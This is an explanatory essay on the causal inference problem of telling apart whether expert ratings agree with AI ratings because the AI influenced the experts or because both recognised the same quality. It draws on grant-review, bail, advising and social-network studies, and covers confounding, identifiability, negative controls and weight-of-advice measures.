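# Telling Influence from Shared Correctness When AI Ratings and Expert Ratings Agree

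## How a machine rating and an expert rating come to agree

When an AI system and a human expert give an item the same rating, both may have recognised the same facts about it, or the expert may have seen the machine's rating and moved towards it. The ratings look the same either way. Finding out how much each explanation contributed is a problem in causal inference, the part of statistics that deals with what would have happened if something had been different.

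In a hypothetical example, a research funder asks experts to score grant proposals from 1 to 10. The screen shows an AI system's score beside each proposal, on the same scale. After several hundred proposals, an analyst compares the two sets of scores and finds a clear positive correlation.

Some real funders are close to this invented example. *AI-assisted prescreening of biomedical research proposals* (Carbonell Cortés, Parra-Rojas and colleagues, 2024) describes how the "la Caixa" Foundation, a Spanish charity, uses AI to flag applications that are unlikely to succeed among the 500 to 700 its health research programme receives each year. In one biomedical call, the system screened out about one application in six, and two human reviewers checked those rejections, according to the news outlet Science|Business. Spain's innovation agency, CDTI, is studying influence itself. In Innovation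 Growth Lab's *Neotec Shadow Experiment*, assessors work on real funding proposals outside the official process, partly so that researchers can see how the assessors respond to AI recommendations.

M is the machine rating, E is the expert rating, and Q is the proposal's unobserved quality, meaning the facts that a good rating should reflect but that the analyst does not have on file. Q is hard to measure. Experts often disagree sharply about proposals, and later success is a poor substitute for a true score, since a sound idea for a vaccine can fail because of unforeseeable side effects. *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models* (Thelwall, Pride and colleagues, 2026) compared scores from six AI models with reviewers' scores on 2,267 British applications. It used the average reviewer score as the best available stand-in for quality. The best model's scores had a rank correlation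 of 0.26 with that average, where 0 means no relation and 1 means the same order. The correlation with individual reviewers' scores was 0.19, and the reviewers' scores correlated with one another at only 0.24.

The funder has practical reasons to care where such a correlation comes from. A matching expert score justifies more trust than the AI score alone only if the expert judged independently rather than copying. Developers also validate rating systems against expert ratings, and if those experts saw the system's output, the test partly compares the system with itself. The source of the agreement also matters for oversight. Carbonell Cortés and colleagues read Article 14 of the EU's AI Act as requiring that the people overseeing a high-risk system be able to disregard or reverse its output, and they want la Caixa's reviewers to have full autonomy to ratify or revoke a flag. A reviewer can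 formally have that autonomy and still confirm nearly every flag just because the system raised it.

### Routes to agreement

A causal diagram has an arrow from each cause to its effect. The funder's correlation could come from any of five such diagrams.

The machine rating can influence the expert rating (M → E). Whatever the proposal's merits, an expert who would have given it a 6 may give it an 8 after seeing the machine's 8. The reasons given with a score can also influence her. In *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) had 228 evaluators screen 48 innovations with no AI, with only an AI recommendation, or with a recommendation and written reasons. They suspect that the written reasons may lead evaluators to reject more of the promising but unconventional ideas.

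In **shared correctness** (M ← Q → E), the proposal's quality (Q), such as a sound design, raises the AI score (M) and, separately, the expert score (E). No arrow joins M and E, so hiding the AI scores from the experts would not change the expert scores. In *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?*, Sandström and Thelwall (2026) ran current models on 142 fellowship applications that Swedish experts had scored in 1994. The correlations with the expert scores averaged 0.22, and the highest was 0.33. The 1994 reviewers cannot have seen the AI scores, so a correlation of that size can arise without influence. It is less clear whether quality produced it, because the models did about as well from titles and summaries as from full proposals. Sandström and Thelwall therefore call the scores pattern-based guesses. They note that models scoring journal articles may be picking up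 topics and methods that reviewers in a field happen to favour.

**A shared cue (M ← C → E).** C is a feature unrelated to quality that moves the machine rating (M) and the expert rating (E) in the same direction. Polished prose is the obvious candidate. *Beyond Better Ideas* (2026) compared AI judges with a human panel on each criterion, and the AI judges most consistently approached human-level agreement on detail and clarity. This is suggestive at most, because clear writing is partly a merit. Reviewers cannot credit a method they cannot follow. Fluency becomes a cue of this kind when it earns points by itself, and Carbonell Cortés and colleagues warn that readability measures could disadvantage applicants who do not speak English.

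Some surface features change only one of the ratings. *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology II* (2026) compared human-written and AI-written proposals across eight projects. Human reviewers gave both kinds about 3.5 on average, while two AI reviewers scored the AI-written ones roughly a point higher than the human-written ones. AI authorship raised the machine rating there but not the expert rating, so the two diverged.

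Suppose the developers trained the AI system on **past expert ratings** from the funder's earlier rounds (past E → M). M is then partly a forecast of how this funder's experts score. If the experts have a lasting prejudice, say against small laboratories, it affects both M, through the past ratings, and today's E. The two scores then agree even though no expert has seen the AI's rating and laboratory size has nothing to do with Q. Carbonell Cortés and colleagues relay the concern that a high correlation with reviewers may only show that an algorithm is replicating old biases. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) describes the general pattern, in which a model learns from past decisions and informs the next ones. Once those new decisions are added to the training data, the AI's influence on experts in one round becomes part of what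 it is trained on for another.

This route may have affected even the Swedish scores. Funded researchers mention their grants in CVs and papers, so the models' training data may include traces of the 1994 outcomes. Sandström and Thelwall think this is unlikely to matter, because language models rarely get basic facts right even about highly cited articles.

**Selection (M → S ← E)** can produce agreement when S, which records whether a proposal enters the data set, depends on both ratings. According to Sandström and Thelwall, La Caixa rejects a proposal without full review only if the model and two human reviewers all judge it weak. An analyst who looked only at these early rejections would find perfect agreement, because proposals on which the ratings differed would not be among them. This can happen even if both ratings are random. Suppose M and E are each set by a coin toss between "weak"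 and "strong" for 100 proposals. About 25 proposals will fall into each of the four combinations, so an analyst who keeps only the matching pairs will have about 50 proposals, all showing agreement. Statisticians call S a collider because both arrows point to it. A funder could create one by accident, for instance by dropping "discrepant" cases while cleaning its data.

Hiding M from experts does not fully prevent machines from influencing their ratings. Sandström and Thelwall point out that reviewers often use language models even when told not to. In their data, the models agreed with one another (0.34) more than with the experts (0.22), so an expert who has never seen the funder's AI score may still have picked up a similar judgment from a chatbot.

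### Several routes at once

These routes can operate together, as they did in a criminal court in Dane County, Wisconsin. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, studied an algorithm used there that recommends either cash bail or release on a signature. The algorithm produced a recommendation in every case, but the judge saw it only in a random subset. The judge's decision matched the recommendation in 69.9% of cases when the judge had not seen it and in 75.5% when the judge had. The difference of about 5.6 percentage points (standard error 2.0) is the recommendation's influence on the judge.

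Most of the agreement existed without the algorithm's influence. The judge released about 75% of arrestees on a signature, and the algorithm recommended it for about 64%. At those rates, two unrelated deciders would match in about 57% of cases. That leaves about 13 points that neither influence nor base rates explain. Presumably they come from facts about the arrestee that affected both decisions, though the match rates cannot show whether those facts were good grounds for bail or merely shared cues. Someone who knew only the 75.5% match rate could have attributed it to a judge deferring to a machine or to two sound assessments, and either explanation would have been partly right.

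### Influence in terms of what the expert would have done

A precise definition requires ratings that the expert never gave. E(m) is the rating an expert would give a particular proposal if the screen showed the machine rating m, and E(hidden) is the rating she would give if it showed no machine rating. Statisticians call these potential outcomes. *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2024) uses the same approach for yes-or-no choices, with one "potential decision" for each recommendation and one for no recommendation.

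There is influence when these ratings are not all the same. Suppose the AI score is 8 and the proposal deserves an 8. Three experts might have the following potential ratings:

| Expert | E(hidden) | E(3) | E(8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes no notice of the screen | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Follows the screen | 6 | 5 | 8 |
| Right unaided, but would follow the screen | 8 | 5 | 8 |

All three experts enter an 8. The analyst never sees the other columns, which show what each expert would have entered alone or after seeing a different machine rating, so a correlation cannot show whether the machine influenced them. The last expert is hard to classify. She would have entered an 8 alone, so her agreement reflects the quality of the proposal, but she would have entered a 5 if the screen had shown a 3. Her rating involves both influence and shared correctness, and whether she counts as influenced depends on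 whether the analyst compares it with the rating she would have given alone or the one she would have given after seeing a 3.

The notation E(m) assumes that the expert's response depends only on the score she sees, when her earlier experience with the system may matter as much. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, therefore let each decision depend on everything the person has seen so far. Of the 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance in their review, only 51 dealt with changes in behaviour as people gain experience with the system. The expert's response also depends on how the system scores in general, as McLaughlin and Spiess point out for recommendations. If a system gives almost everything an 8, the expert learns very little from an 8. M must also be distinguished from its display, because a system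 can log a score that no expert sees. M therefore exists for every proposal, even where the expert rated it blind.

### Confounders and endogeneity

A confounder is a common cause of both ratings that makes them correlate even if neither influences the other. Quality, polished prose and prejudice against small laboratories are all examples. Quality counts as a confounder here because the question is how far M moves E, and answering it means separating that effect from anything else that ties the two ratings together. This holds even though the funder would be delighted to learn that quality explains the agreement.

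Economists call this problem endogeneity, a correlation between an explanatory variable and the unmeasured causes of the outcome. An analyst fits the line E = a + bM + u, where b is the number of points by which the expert score E rises with each extra point of AI score M, and u is everything else that affects the expert score. She can read b as influence only if M is unrelated to u. But u includes quality, Q, and M rises with Q, so b includes some of quality's effect on the expert score. A funder cannot solve this by buying a better AI system. An AI score unrelated to quality would be useless, and the more closely M follows Q, the more of Q's effect on the expert score ends up in b.

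### Raters who never communicate

If the experts never saw the AI scores and the AI system had no access to theirs, the classic explanation for a correlation between the two is a common cause. The idea comes from the philosopher Hans Reichenbach's *The Direction of Time* (1956). As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach's Common Cause Principle* (2020) states it, if two events A and B occur together more often than chance would predict, so that P(A and B) > P(A)P(B), then A causes B, B causes A, or an earlier common cause Z makes both more likely. In the last case, Z "screens off" A from B, meaning that P(A and B | Z) = P(A | Z)P(B | Z), and the same holds in the absence of Z. Once we know whether Z occurred, A carries no further information about B.

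Suppose half of the funder's proposals are strong. The AI system and the expert, with no contact between them, each give a high score to 80% of strong proposals and 20% of weak ones, so each scores half of all proposals high. If their scores were unrelated, 25% of proposals would get high scores from both, but 34% do. Among the strong proposals alone, 64% get high scores from both. This is the rate expected from unrelated scores (0.8 × 0.8), so the scores are uncorrelated within that group.

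If polished prose had also affected both scores, they would still be correlated after holding correctness fixed. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2013), in *Independent Opinions?*, give the example of jurors who think better of the defendant in sunny weather. Even among trials of innocent people, one juror's vote then carries information about another's, because the weather affects both. On their account, opinions that do not cause one another become independent only when all their common causes are held fixed.

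So if two raters have had no contact, the principle rules out influence and leaves one or more common causes, which it does not identify. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Confusions Involving the Common Cause Principle* cautions that a variable can pass the screening-off test without being a common cause. Not every correlation in a data set requires a common cause, either. Sea levels in Venice and bread prices in London have both risen for centuries with no known common cause, and AI scores that gradually rise after a software update could likewise correlate with scores from experts who grow lenient towards the end of a round. Selection on agreement is another exception, as the coin tosses showed.

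The rating procedure can also give raters a common cause for agreeing. In the British data, members of the funding panels agreed with one another more than the initial reviewers did (0.38 against 0.24), though the panels scored only proposals that had survived a first cut. Thelwall and colleagues suggest that panellists may use the scale more consistently. The funder had also given every panellist the initial reviewers' scores and comments before they scored, which would push their ratings together even if they never spoke to each other. Showing every expert an AI score could have the same effect, and agreement among the experts would then not prove that they had rated independently of the AI.

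## Why a correlation cannot show influence

Giving quality its own term in the equation, instead of leaving it inside u, makes it possible to work out how far the slope misstates influence. Let every variable be a difference from its average, and suppose that

M = Q + e

E = bM + gQ + u

The machine rating M is the proposal's quality Q plus an error e. The expert rating E rises by b points for each extra point of M that the expert sees on the screen, so b measures the influence. E also rises by g points for each point of quality that the expert recognises in the proposal itself. The term u contains all other causes of E, and Q, e and u are unrelated to one another.

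An analyst who has only the two ratings fits a line with slope Cov(M, E)/Var(M). Substituting the formula for E gives Cov(M, E) = b·Var(M) + g·Cov(M, Q), because u is unrelated to M. Cov(M, Q) is just Var(Q), because M is quality plus unrelated error. Dividing by Var(M) leaves

slope = b + g · Var(Q)/Var(M)

The bias is g·Var(Q)/Var(M), where Var(Q)/Var(M) is the share of the variation in machine ratings that comes from quality. It disappears only if the experts don't recognise quality for themselves (g = 0) or the machine rating is unrelated to quality. If the machine rates quality perfectly, the share is 1 and the slope is b + g.

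### Two panels with the same records

Suppose Var(Q) and Var(e) both equal 1, so Var(M) is 2. An independent panel responds only to quality. A deferential panel learns nothing from the proposals and changes its rating by half a point for each one-point change in the AI rating on the screen.

| | Independent panel | Deferential panel |
|---|---|---|
| Influence, b | 0 | 0.5 |
| Response to quality, g | 1 | 0 |
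| Variance of u | 1 | 1.5 |
| Variance of E | 2 | 2 |
| Covariance of M and E | 1 | 1 |
| Slope of E on M | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Correlation of M and E | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Change in E if the screen shows one point more | 0 | 0.5 |
| Correlation of E with quality | 0.71 | 0.35 |

If Q, e and u follow normal distributions, the means, variances and covariance of M and E determine their entire joint distribution. These are equal for the two panels, so the joint distribution is too. Collecting ten times as many proposals would give the analyst a more precise estimate of the 0.5 slope but would not show what produced it. The panels differ only in the last two rows and in b, g and u, none of which she can calculate from M and E. Mixtures fit equally well. For example, b = 0.25 with g = 0.5 also gives a slope of 0.5.

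Statisticians call an effect identifiable if every causal model that could have produced the observed data gives the same value for it. Influence is not identifiable from a table of machine and expert ratings, whether or not the ratings are normally distributed or linearly related. Two different processes could produce any such table. In one, each expert sees the machine rating and chooses a score with the frequencies the table shows for that rating. In the other, the machine rating exactly records some feature of the proposal, and experts who never see the rating notice the same feature and choose their scores with the same frequencies.

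### Controlling for quality

Adding a noisy measure of quality to the regression only partly corrects the slope. Let Z = Q + v be a score from an outside reviewer who never saw the machine rating, whose error v has the same variance as the machine's (Var(v) = 1). For the independent panel, adding Z lowers the slope on M from 1/2 to 1/3, whereas a full correction would lower it to 0.

This happens because the panel's scores depend on quality, which the regression can estimate only from M and Z. These are equally good clues, so they get equal weight, and M keeps a positive slope although nobody looked at it. With n controls like Z, M's slope is 1/(n + 2), which is 1/10 for eight controls and 1/22 for twenty. Even this slow decline requires the controls' errors to be unrelated. If the outside reviewers all worked from the same misleading summary, and so shared an error with a variance of 1,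 the slope would never fall below 1/3, however many reviewers the funder hired.

In *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, Westfall and Yarkoni (2016) simulated 120 summer days on which heat raised both ice-cream sales and swimming-pool deaths. The two correlated at 0.49. Controlling for recorded temperature reduced the correlation to −0.02, but controlling for people's ratings of how hot it felt reduced it only to 0.33. Those ratings had a reliability of 0.40, meaning that 40% of their variance reflected the actual temperature. When the simulation was repeated 10,000 times, the spurious link persisted after controlling for the ratings in 92% of the runs.

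Large samples make such mistakes more likely, because they make even a small leftover slope statistically significant. In one of Westfall and Yarkoni's scenarios, with 30,000 observations, modest correlations of 0.2 and a reliability of 0.4, a test designed to give false positives 5% of the time gives them 76% of the time. With a reliability of 0.8, the rate is still 25%. Individual reviewers are probably worse controls than the heat ratings were, because reviewers agreed only weakly with one another in the British grant data. Westfall and Yarkoni recommend structural equation models, which can allow for measurement error, but the correction depends on how large the analyst assumes that error is.

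The same thing happens with real data. Press (2025), in *Correlated Confounding Variables Are Not Easily Controlled for in Large Survey Research*, used a US survey of 56,705 people to test a deliberately implausible idea, that drinking alcohol directly leads people to inhale substances such as lighter gas and spray paint. After he controlled for background characteristics such as age and income, drinking still predicted the use of all 11 inhalants he examined. The associations shrank when he added marijuana use as a control, and shrank further when he added hallucinogens and then cigarettes, but three were still statistically significant after more than 20 controls. Press treats the steady shrinkage as a warning that the survey may be missing other common causes. In his simulations, where a single hidden trait influenced every answer, the spurious coefficient shrank roughly in proportion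 to 1/(n + 2), where n is the number of predictors.

### Influence behind a weak correlation

The bias can also hide influence. Suppose experts recognise quality (g = 1) but distrust the AI system, and take off half a point for each extra point in the AI rating they see (b = −0.5). The slope is −0.5 + 0.5 = 0. The analyst finds no correlation, although seeing the AI ratings changed nearly every score.

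The correlation can also be zero when the AI ratings influence experts, if something else the experts know pushes their ratings in the opposite direction. Suppose the common cause is formulaic polish, C, instead of quality, so that the AI rating is M = C + e. Experts subtract one point for each point of polish but add half a point for each point of the AI rating they see, so their rating is E = 0.5M − C + u. If C and e have equal variances, the slope of E on M is 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.

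Influence can also be hidden when experts respond to the AI in opposite ways. If half of them move their ratings towards the AI's and the other half move theirs away by the same amount, the average effect is zero. A randomised experiment that reported only the average would also miss this influence.

Influence can leave a correlation of exactly zero only if another effect cancels it exactly, which would be a coincidence. Many methods for inferring causes from data rely on the assumption, called faithfulness, that such coincidences don't occur. But a partial cancellation, which requires no coincidence, is enough to make a correlation weak.

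A correlation can even have the opposite sign from the causal effect. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, a chapter on the theory of causal models, describes an imaginary drug that 74% of its takers survive, compared with 32% of other patients. If doctors gave it to everyone, 25% would survive, and if they gave it to nobody, 40% would. The drug helps the quarter of patients who have a natural resistance to the disease and harms the rest. Doctors prescribe it mainly to patients with a symptom that only resistant people have, so most people who take it were likely to survive anyway. Similarly, in the funder's case, strong proposals could get high scores from both raters even if a high machine score made the experts harsher.

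### Contagion among friends

Sociologists have argued over a similar problem in social networks. Friends tend to behave alike, either because they influence one another (contagion) or because similar people become friends (homophily). *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies* (Shalizi and Thomas, 2010) proves that observational data cannot separate the two if the similarity involves traits nobody recorded.

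In their example, Joey jumps off a bridge, and later his friend Ian does too. Joey's jump is evidence that he likes thrills. Because they are friends, Ian probably likes thrills as well, which makes him more likely to jump. Joey's behaviour therefore predicts Ian's even if Ian never heard about it. Controlling for the friends' earlier behaviour or recorded traits does not remove this connection, and neither does assuming that all the relationships are linear. The machine and the expert are in the same position, except that they are connected by the proposal they both rate.

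The AI score always comes before the expert's, but this order does not help show that the AI influenced the expert. Ogburn (2017), in *Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data*, explains why. Pat and Lee, two students, become friends because injuries have forced both of them to give up running. Pat gains weight within months and Lee gains it later, so it looks as if Pat influenced Lee. Controlling for their starting weights does not help, because the injuries go on affecting their weight afterwards. A funder has the same difficulty with resubmitted proposals. If the applicants have improved a proposal, both the AI score and the expert score may rise, and controlling for last year's scores does not account for the improvement.

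Some researchers looked for an asymmetry instead. If Ian names Joey as a friend but Joey does not name Ian, influence should run mainly from Joey to Ian, whereas similarity should be the same in both directions. A larger regression coefficient for Joey's effect on Ian than for Ian's on Joey would then be evidence of influence. Christakis and Fowler used this argument in a 2007 study of the spread of obesity.

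Shalizi and Thomas tested the argument on simulated networks of 400 people who had no influence on one another. Each person had a hidden trait that drove their behaviour, made friends mostly with similar people, and named one friend, favouring people near the middle of the trait's range. Without influence, the difference between the two coefficients should have been positive in about half of the 5,000 runs, but it was positive in about 77%. The asymmetry arose because the people named differed systematically from those who named them and the trait affected behaviour more strongly in some parts of its range than in others. Ogburn adds that similarity need not be mutual. Lee may be more like Pat than any of Pat's other acquaintances are, while Lee has an acquaintance who is more like Lee than Pat is.

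For two ratings, comparing the regression of E on M with the regression of M on E is even less informative. The ratio of the two slopes is always Var(E)/Var(M), so it shows only which rater's scores vary more. An analyst could instead compare experts who saw the AI scores with experts who did not, which is closer to the friendship test. But if the funder displayed scores only in fields where the AI system performs well, the correlation would be higher in those fields even if the scores had not influenced the experts.

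In *Detecting implausible social network effects in acne, height, and headaches*, Cohen-Cole and Fletcher (2008) applied the standard network methods to data on several thousand American adolescents, looking at outcomes that friends are unlikely to pass on. They found apparent effects of friends even on height.

### The college advising proof

The theory of causal models divides questions into three layers: what we can learn by observing, what would happen if we intervened, and what would have happened in a particular case if things had been different. Correlation belongs to the first layer and influence to the other two. According to *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026), Bareinboim and colleagues proved in 2022 that for almost all causal models, observational data do not settle questions in the second and third layers.

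Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues (2025) prove a result of this kind in *Discretion in the Loop* for advisers at Georgia State University, who used algorithmic alerts to help them support students. They asked whether the advisers contributed expertise of their own, so the result concerns advisers' actions and students' outcomes, not the influence of a machine rating. An action counts as "expertly targeted" if it improves the student's outcome, the adviser chose it because of a circumstance the algorithm had no data on, and it works better because of that circumstance. In one case, an adviser arranged a timetable with nearby classrooms for a student who could not walk far.

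The proposition is that nobody can detect expert targeting from the algorithm's data, the advisers' actions and the students' outcomes alone. To prove it, Schechtman and colleagues construct two causal models that produce identical data, only one of which contains expert targeting. Their construction leaves one probability free. Setting it to one half gives the following two imaginary universities, each with 800 students:

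- At one university, 400 students have a hidden circumstance that the adviser notices. She helps all of them, and all succeed. She also helps 200 of the others, chosen at random, and 100 of those succeed.
- At the other university, there are no hidden circumstances. The adviser helps 600 students at random, and 500 succeed.

Both universities record 500 students who got help and succeeded, 100 who got help and did not succeed, and 200 who got no help and did not succeed. Help matters at both, since nobody succeeds without it, but only one of the advisers uses private knowledge. The independent and deferential panels likewise have different mechanisms, with the noise adjusted until their records match.

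A correlation can still support a weaker conclusion. Schechtman and colleagues show that if actions and outcomes remain related after accounting for the algorithm's data, then the actions affect outcomes, hidden information affects the actions, or both. They therefore also read the advisers' written comments for evidence of how the advisers made their choices. Their paper also gives a real-world example of the sign problem. Advice that helps struggling students can correlate with bad outcomes because advisers give it to the students most at risk.

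### Assumptions that would restore identification

Measuring every common cause accurately would solve the problem, but Shalizi and Thomas call that proposal Utopian. They point out that recording the hidden traits that affect one side of the relationship is enough. This could work for AI systems, whose inputs are on file. An analyst could compare only proposals with identical inputs, so that quality could no longer make the AI ratings differ. The scores would still have to vary for some other reason, such as randomness between runs or a software update, because a system that always gives the same text the same score would leave her nothing to compare.

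Another approach uses a machine rating that could not have influenced anyone. Suppose the funder also runs a second AI system, equally accurate but with unrelated errors, and shows nobody its scores. For the independent panel, the slope of E on the hidden score is 0.5, the same as on the displayed score. For the deferential panel, the slope on the hidden score is only 0.25, and the gap between its two slopes shows the influence. Shalizi and Thomas describe a study of widowhood by Elwert and Christakis that uses the same logic, with ex-wives in place of the hidden system.

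The calculation relies on the demanding assumption that the hidden system is related to quality, and to every shared cue, exactly as strongly as the displayed system is. If the hidden system's score rose by only 0.8 points per point of quality, the calculation would give an influence of about 0.17 for the independent panel, where the true influence is zero.

A blind rating from another expert can be used alongside the hidden score. Both are negative controls, variables that share the hidden common cause but are not part of the effect in question. *Identification and Estimation of Causal Peer Effects Using Double Negative Controls* (2021) explains how to use two of them together, and notes that methods with only one kind need much stronger assumptions. With both, the linear model no longer requires the two systems to be equally accurate. It requires instead that the blind expert's errors be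 unrelated to those of both systems, and that the hidden system's errors be unrelated to the other causes of the expert rating. Polished prose could break both conditions. It would then act as a further confounder that this pair of controls could not remove, unless the two experts weighed polish against quality in the same proportion.

With enough data, an analyst may be able to reconstruct the hidden cause. *Estimating Causal Peer Influence in Homophilous Social Networks by Inferring Latent Locations* (Shalizi and McFowland, 2016) shows that the full pattern of friendships in a large network can reveal people's hidden traits accurately enough to estimate influence. The network must have grown in one of certain specified ways, and the reconstructed traits must capture everything besides influence that links friends' behaviour. Shalizi and McFowland stress that the second condition is an assumption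 about behaviour, which researchers have to defend with knowledge of the particular case. The funder could similarly buy many blind ratings of each proposal, but this is expensive and works only if the blind reviewers do not share errors.

Randomising the score shown to experts removes the bias most directly. A score set by chance alone is unrelated to quality, so the term with g drops out and the slope equals b. However, experts will see some misleading scores, which may be hard to justify when real grants are at stake.

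An analyst who cannot accept any of these assumptions can look for bounds on the influence instead of a single figure. Calculating those bounds requires more than the regression coefficient, because suitable hidden causes can produce any coefficient, as Shalizi and Thomas show for the linear network model.

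## Choosing which influence to measure

Before estimating influence, an analyst has to decide which effect to measure. Showing experts a machine rating can shift their ratings in general, and it can also pull each rating towards the specific number shown. These effects can differ greatly in size, and a study designed to measure one can miss the other completely.

### Presence and value

The **presence effect** is the change in an expert's rating caused by showing her a machine rating instead of none. For a proposal with machine rating m, it is E(m) − E(hidden), the rating she gives after seeing m minus the rating she would have given without seeing it. The **value effect** is the change caused by showing her a higher machine rating instead of a lower one for the same proposal, such as E(7) − E(3).

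Suppose the funder's experts would give every proposal a 5 if they saw no AI rating. The AI system gives half the proposals a 3 and the rest a 7, and each expert moves one point towards the number displayed. The experts now give the first half a 4 and the second half a 6. Their mean rating is still 5, so comparing average scores with and without the display gives a presence effect of zero, even though the display changed every rating. If the experts would move one point towards whichever number they saw, showing a 7 instead of a 3 raises a proposal's rating by two points, or half a point for each point of M.

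A null effect on average scores therefore doesn't rule out influence. The analyst would have found the influence by looking at low-scoring and high-scoring proposals separately. Counting matches also works, because the match rate can rise whether the AI rating raises or lowers the expert's score. The Dane County bail study measured its presence effect by counting matches.

Conversely, there can be a presence effect with no value effect. Experts who know that a machine has scored the same proposal might read more carefully, find more faults and rate it one point lower, whatever AI score they see. Then E(hidden) might be 6 while E(3) and E(7) are both 5.

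A funder deciding whether to show experts the AI scores needs to know the presence effect. If it has found that its AI system scores polished proposals two points too high, it needs to know the value effect. When that effect is half a point of expert rating per point of AI score, experts who see the scores will rate those proposals one point higher than they otherwise would.

In *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) measured a value effect among 400 South Korean employees. Participants divided a hypothetical pension among eleven investment products, saw either an aggressive or a conservative AI-generated portfolio, assigned at random, and could then revise their choices. On a scale from the conservative recommendation (0) to the aggressive one (1), the final portfolios of participants who saw the aggressive recommendation averaged 0.37 higher than those of participants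 who saw the conservative one (95% confidence interval 0.30 to 0.43). This means about 37% of the difference in advice passed into people's final choices.

The two groups' average portfolios moved in opposite directions, one towards more risk and the other towards less, so pooling them would have hidden much of the effect. But everyone in the experiment received advice. If seeing any recommendation had made people in both groups spread their money more widely, comparing the groups would not have shown it.

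Some presence effects don't appear in the scores. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports experiments in which participants could suspend judgement instead of answering. Without AI, they did so 36% of the time in the first study and 44% in a replication. Participants who could ask an AI for advice suspended judgement substantially less often, and AI advice nearly doubled reported confidence. If grant reviewers behave similarly, some who would have ticked "outside my expertise" will instead enter a score when the AI's is available.

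### Ratings and decisions

Applicants care about grants more than scores. Suppose the funder supports every proposal that scores 6 or more. In the example where the machine ratings were 3 and 7, the mean rating is 5 with or without the display, but half the proposals get grants with it and none do without it. If the funder instead supports the top fifth, a display that lowers every score by one point changes no decisions. A two-point shift can also change the decision on a proposal near the cut-off but not on one far below it.

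It helps to record ratings and decisions separately, because an AI tool can influence one without changing the other. In *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022), 19 veterinary radiologists checked 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings with an AI tool's help. For each finding, the radiologists estimated its likelihood, called it present or absent, and indicated whether they wanted a colleague's second opinion. An AI tool could raise a radiologist's estimate from 20% to 40% without changing the call. It could also make the radiologist less inclined to ask a colleague without changing the call, an effect that an analyst looking only at diagnoses would miss.

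In the pension experiment, the measured influence of the advice depended on the outcome chosen. The two recommendations differed in expected return, and about 39% of that difference passed through to the participants' portfolios. For the number of products held, about 28% of the difference passed through. But the advice had no detectable effect on the Sharpe ratio, a measure of return relative to risk, even though the two recommendations differed on it.

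### The weight of advice

Researchers who study advice often use a before-and-after procedure. The expert records a first rating, sees M, and then records a final rating. The **weight of advice** is the share of the distance from the first rating to the machine rating that the final rating covers:

weight of advice = (final − first) / (M − first)

If an expert first rates a proposal 4, sees a machine rating of 8 and settles on 6, her weight is (6 − 4)/(8 − 4) = 0.5. A weight of 0 means she kept her rating, and 1 means she adopted the machine's. The weight is negative if she moves away from the machine's rating and above 1 if she overshoots it.

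The weight of advice uses information that the final rating alone doesn't contain. As *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018) points out, a person's final answer can be close to a model's because she made a large revision or because her initial answer was already close. The weight of advice is high in the first case and low in the second.

The first fault of this weight is that it is undefined when the expert's first rating equals M, because the denominator is zero, and erratic when the two are close. If the expert starts at 7, sees an M of 8 and ends at 9, her weight is 2. If she ends at 6, it is −1. Near matches will be common on a ten-point scale, and they are the cases the funder most wants to understand, since the question arose from ratings that agree.

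A second look can also move ratings without any advice. Worse, it can move them towards the machine. Suppose the expert's first rating is F = Q + f, where f is her error, and the machine rating is M = Q + e. The errors are unrelated, each with a variance of 1. The expert never sees M, but on rereading the proposal she corrects half of her error, so her final rating is Q + f/2. Her revision is −f/2, and the gap between M and her first rating is e − f. Fitting revisions to gaps over many proposals gives a weight of

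Cov(−f/2, e − f) / Var(e − f) = 0.5/2 = 0.25

The expert appears to move a quarter of the way towards the machine rating, even though she has never seen it. Her correction and the machine rating both point towards the proposal's quality, so shared correctness produces a positive weight of advice.

A control group that rates each proposal twice without seeing advice corrects this fault. The AI system can log a score for the control group's proposals without displaying it, so the analyst can calculate a weight for that group too. Suppose the first rating is 4 and the machine rating is 8 in both groups. The control group ends at 5 on average, and the group that saw the machine rating ends at 6. The weights are 0.25 and 0.5, so half of the apparent weight comes from the second look, and seeing the machine rating accounts for only one point of the two-point increase. The funder would have to assign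 experts to the groups at random, because some experts may reconsider more than others even without advice.

Choi and colleagues had no such group, but they could make a rougher check. The average distance between a participant's portfolio and the recommendation they received fell by 0.11, from 0.52 to 0.41. The distance to the recommendation they did not receive fell by 0.03. General drift would have brought participants closer to both recommendations. Even without drift, some of the 0.03 fall was expected, because the two recommendations lay in broadly similar directions from most starting portfolios.

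The third fault, which is harder to repair, is that committing to a first rating may make an expert less open to the machine's. Fogliato and colleagues showed some radiologists the AI's findings together with the X-ray, and asked others to record a provisional diagnosis before seeing the findings. The second group agreed with the AI less often, whether or not the AI was right, and rarely revised their diagnoses. People may dislike reversing an answer they have entered, or may trust an opinion more after working it out for themselves. Either way, a before-and-after study could underestimate influence in a clinic where experts see the AI's findings from the start. A control group that looks twice can't reveal this, because its members have also committed to a first rating.

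The evidence from 19 radiologists is thin, and Fogliato and colleagues cite mixed results from earlier experiments with lay people. One found that recording an answer first reduced reliance on wrong advice, while another detected no anchoring. However, in a recent shopping experiment with 278 participants, *First Impressions* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) found that AI summaries of product reviews influenced people more when shown before customers' reviews than after. The customers' reviews had a similar influence in either position.

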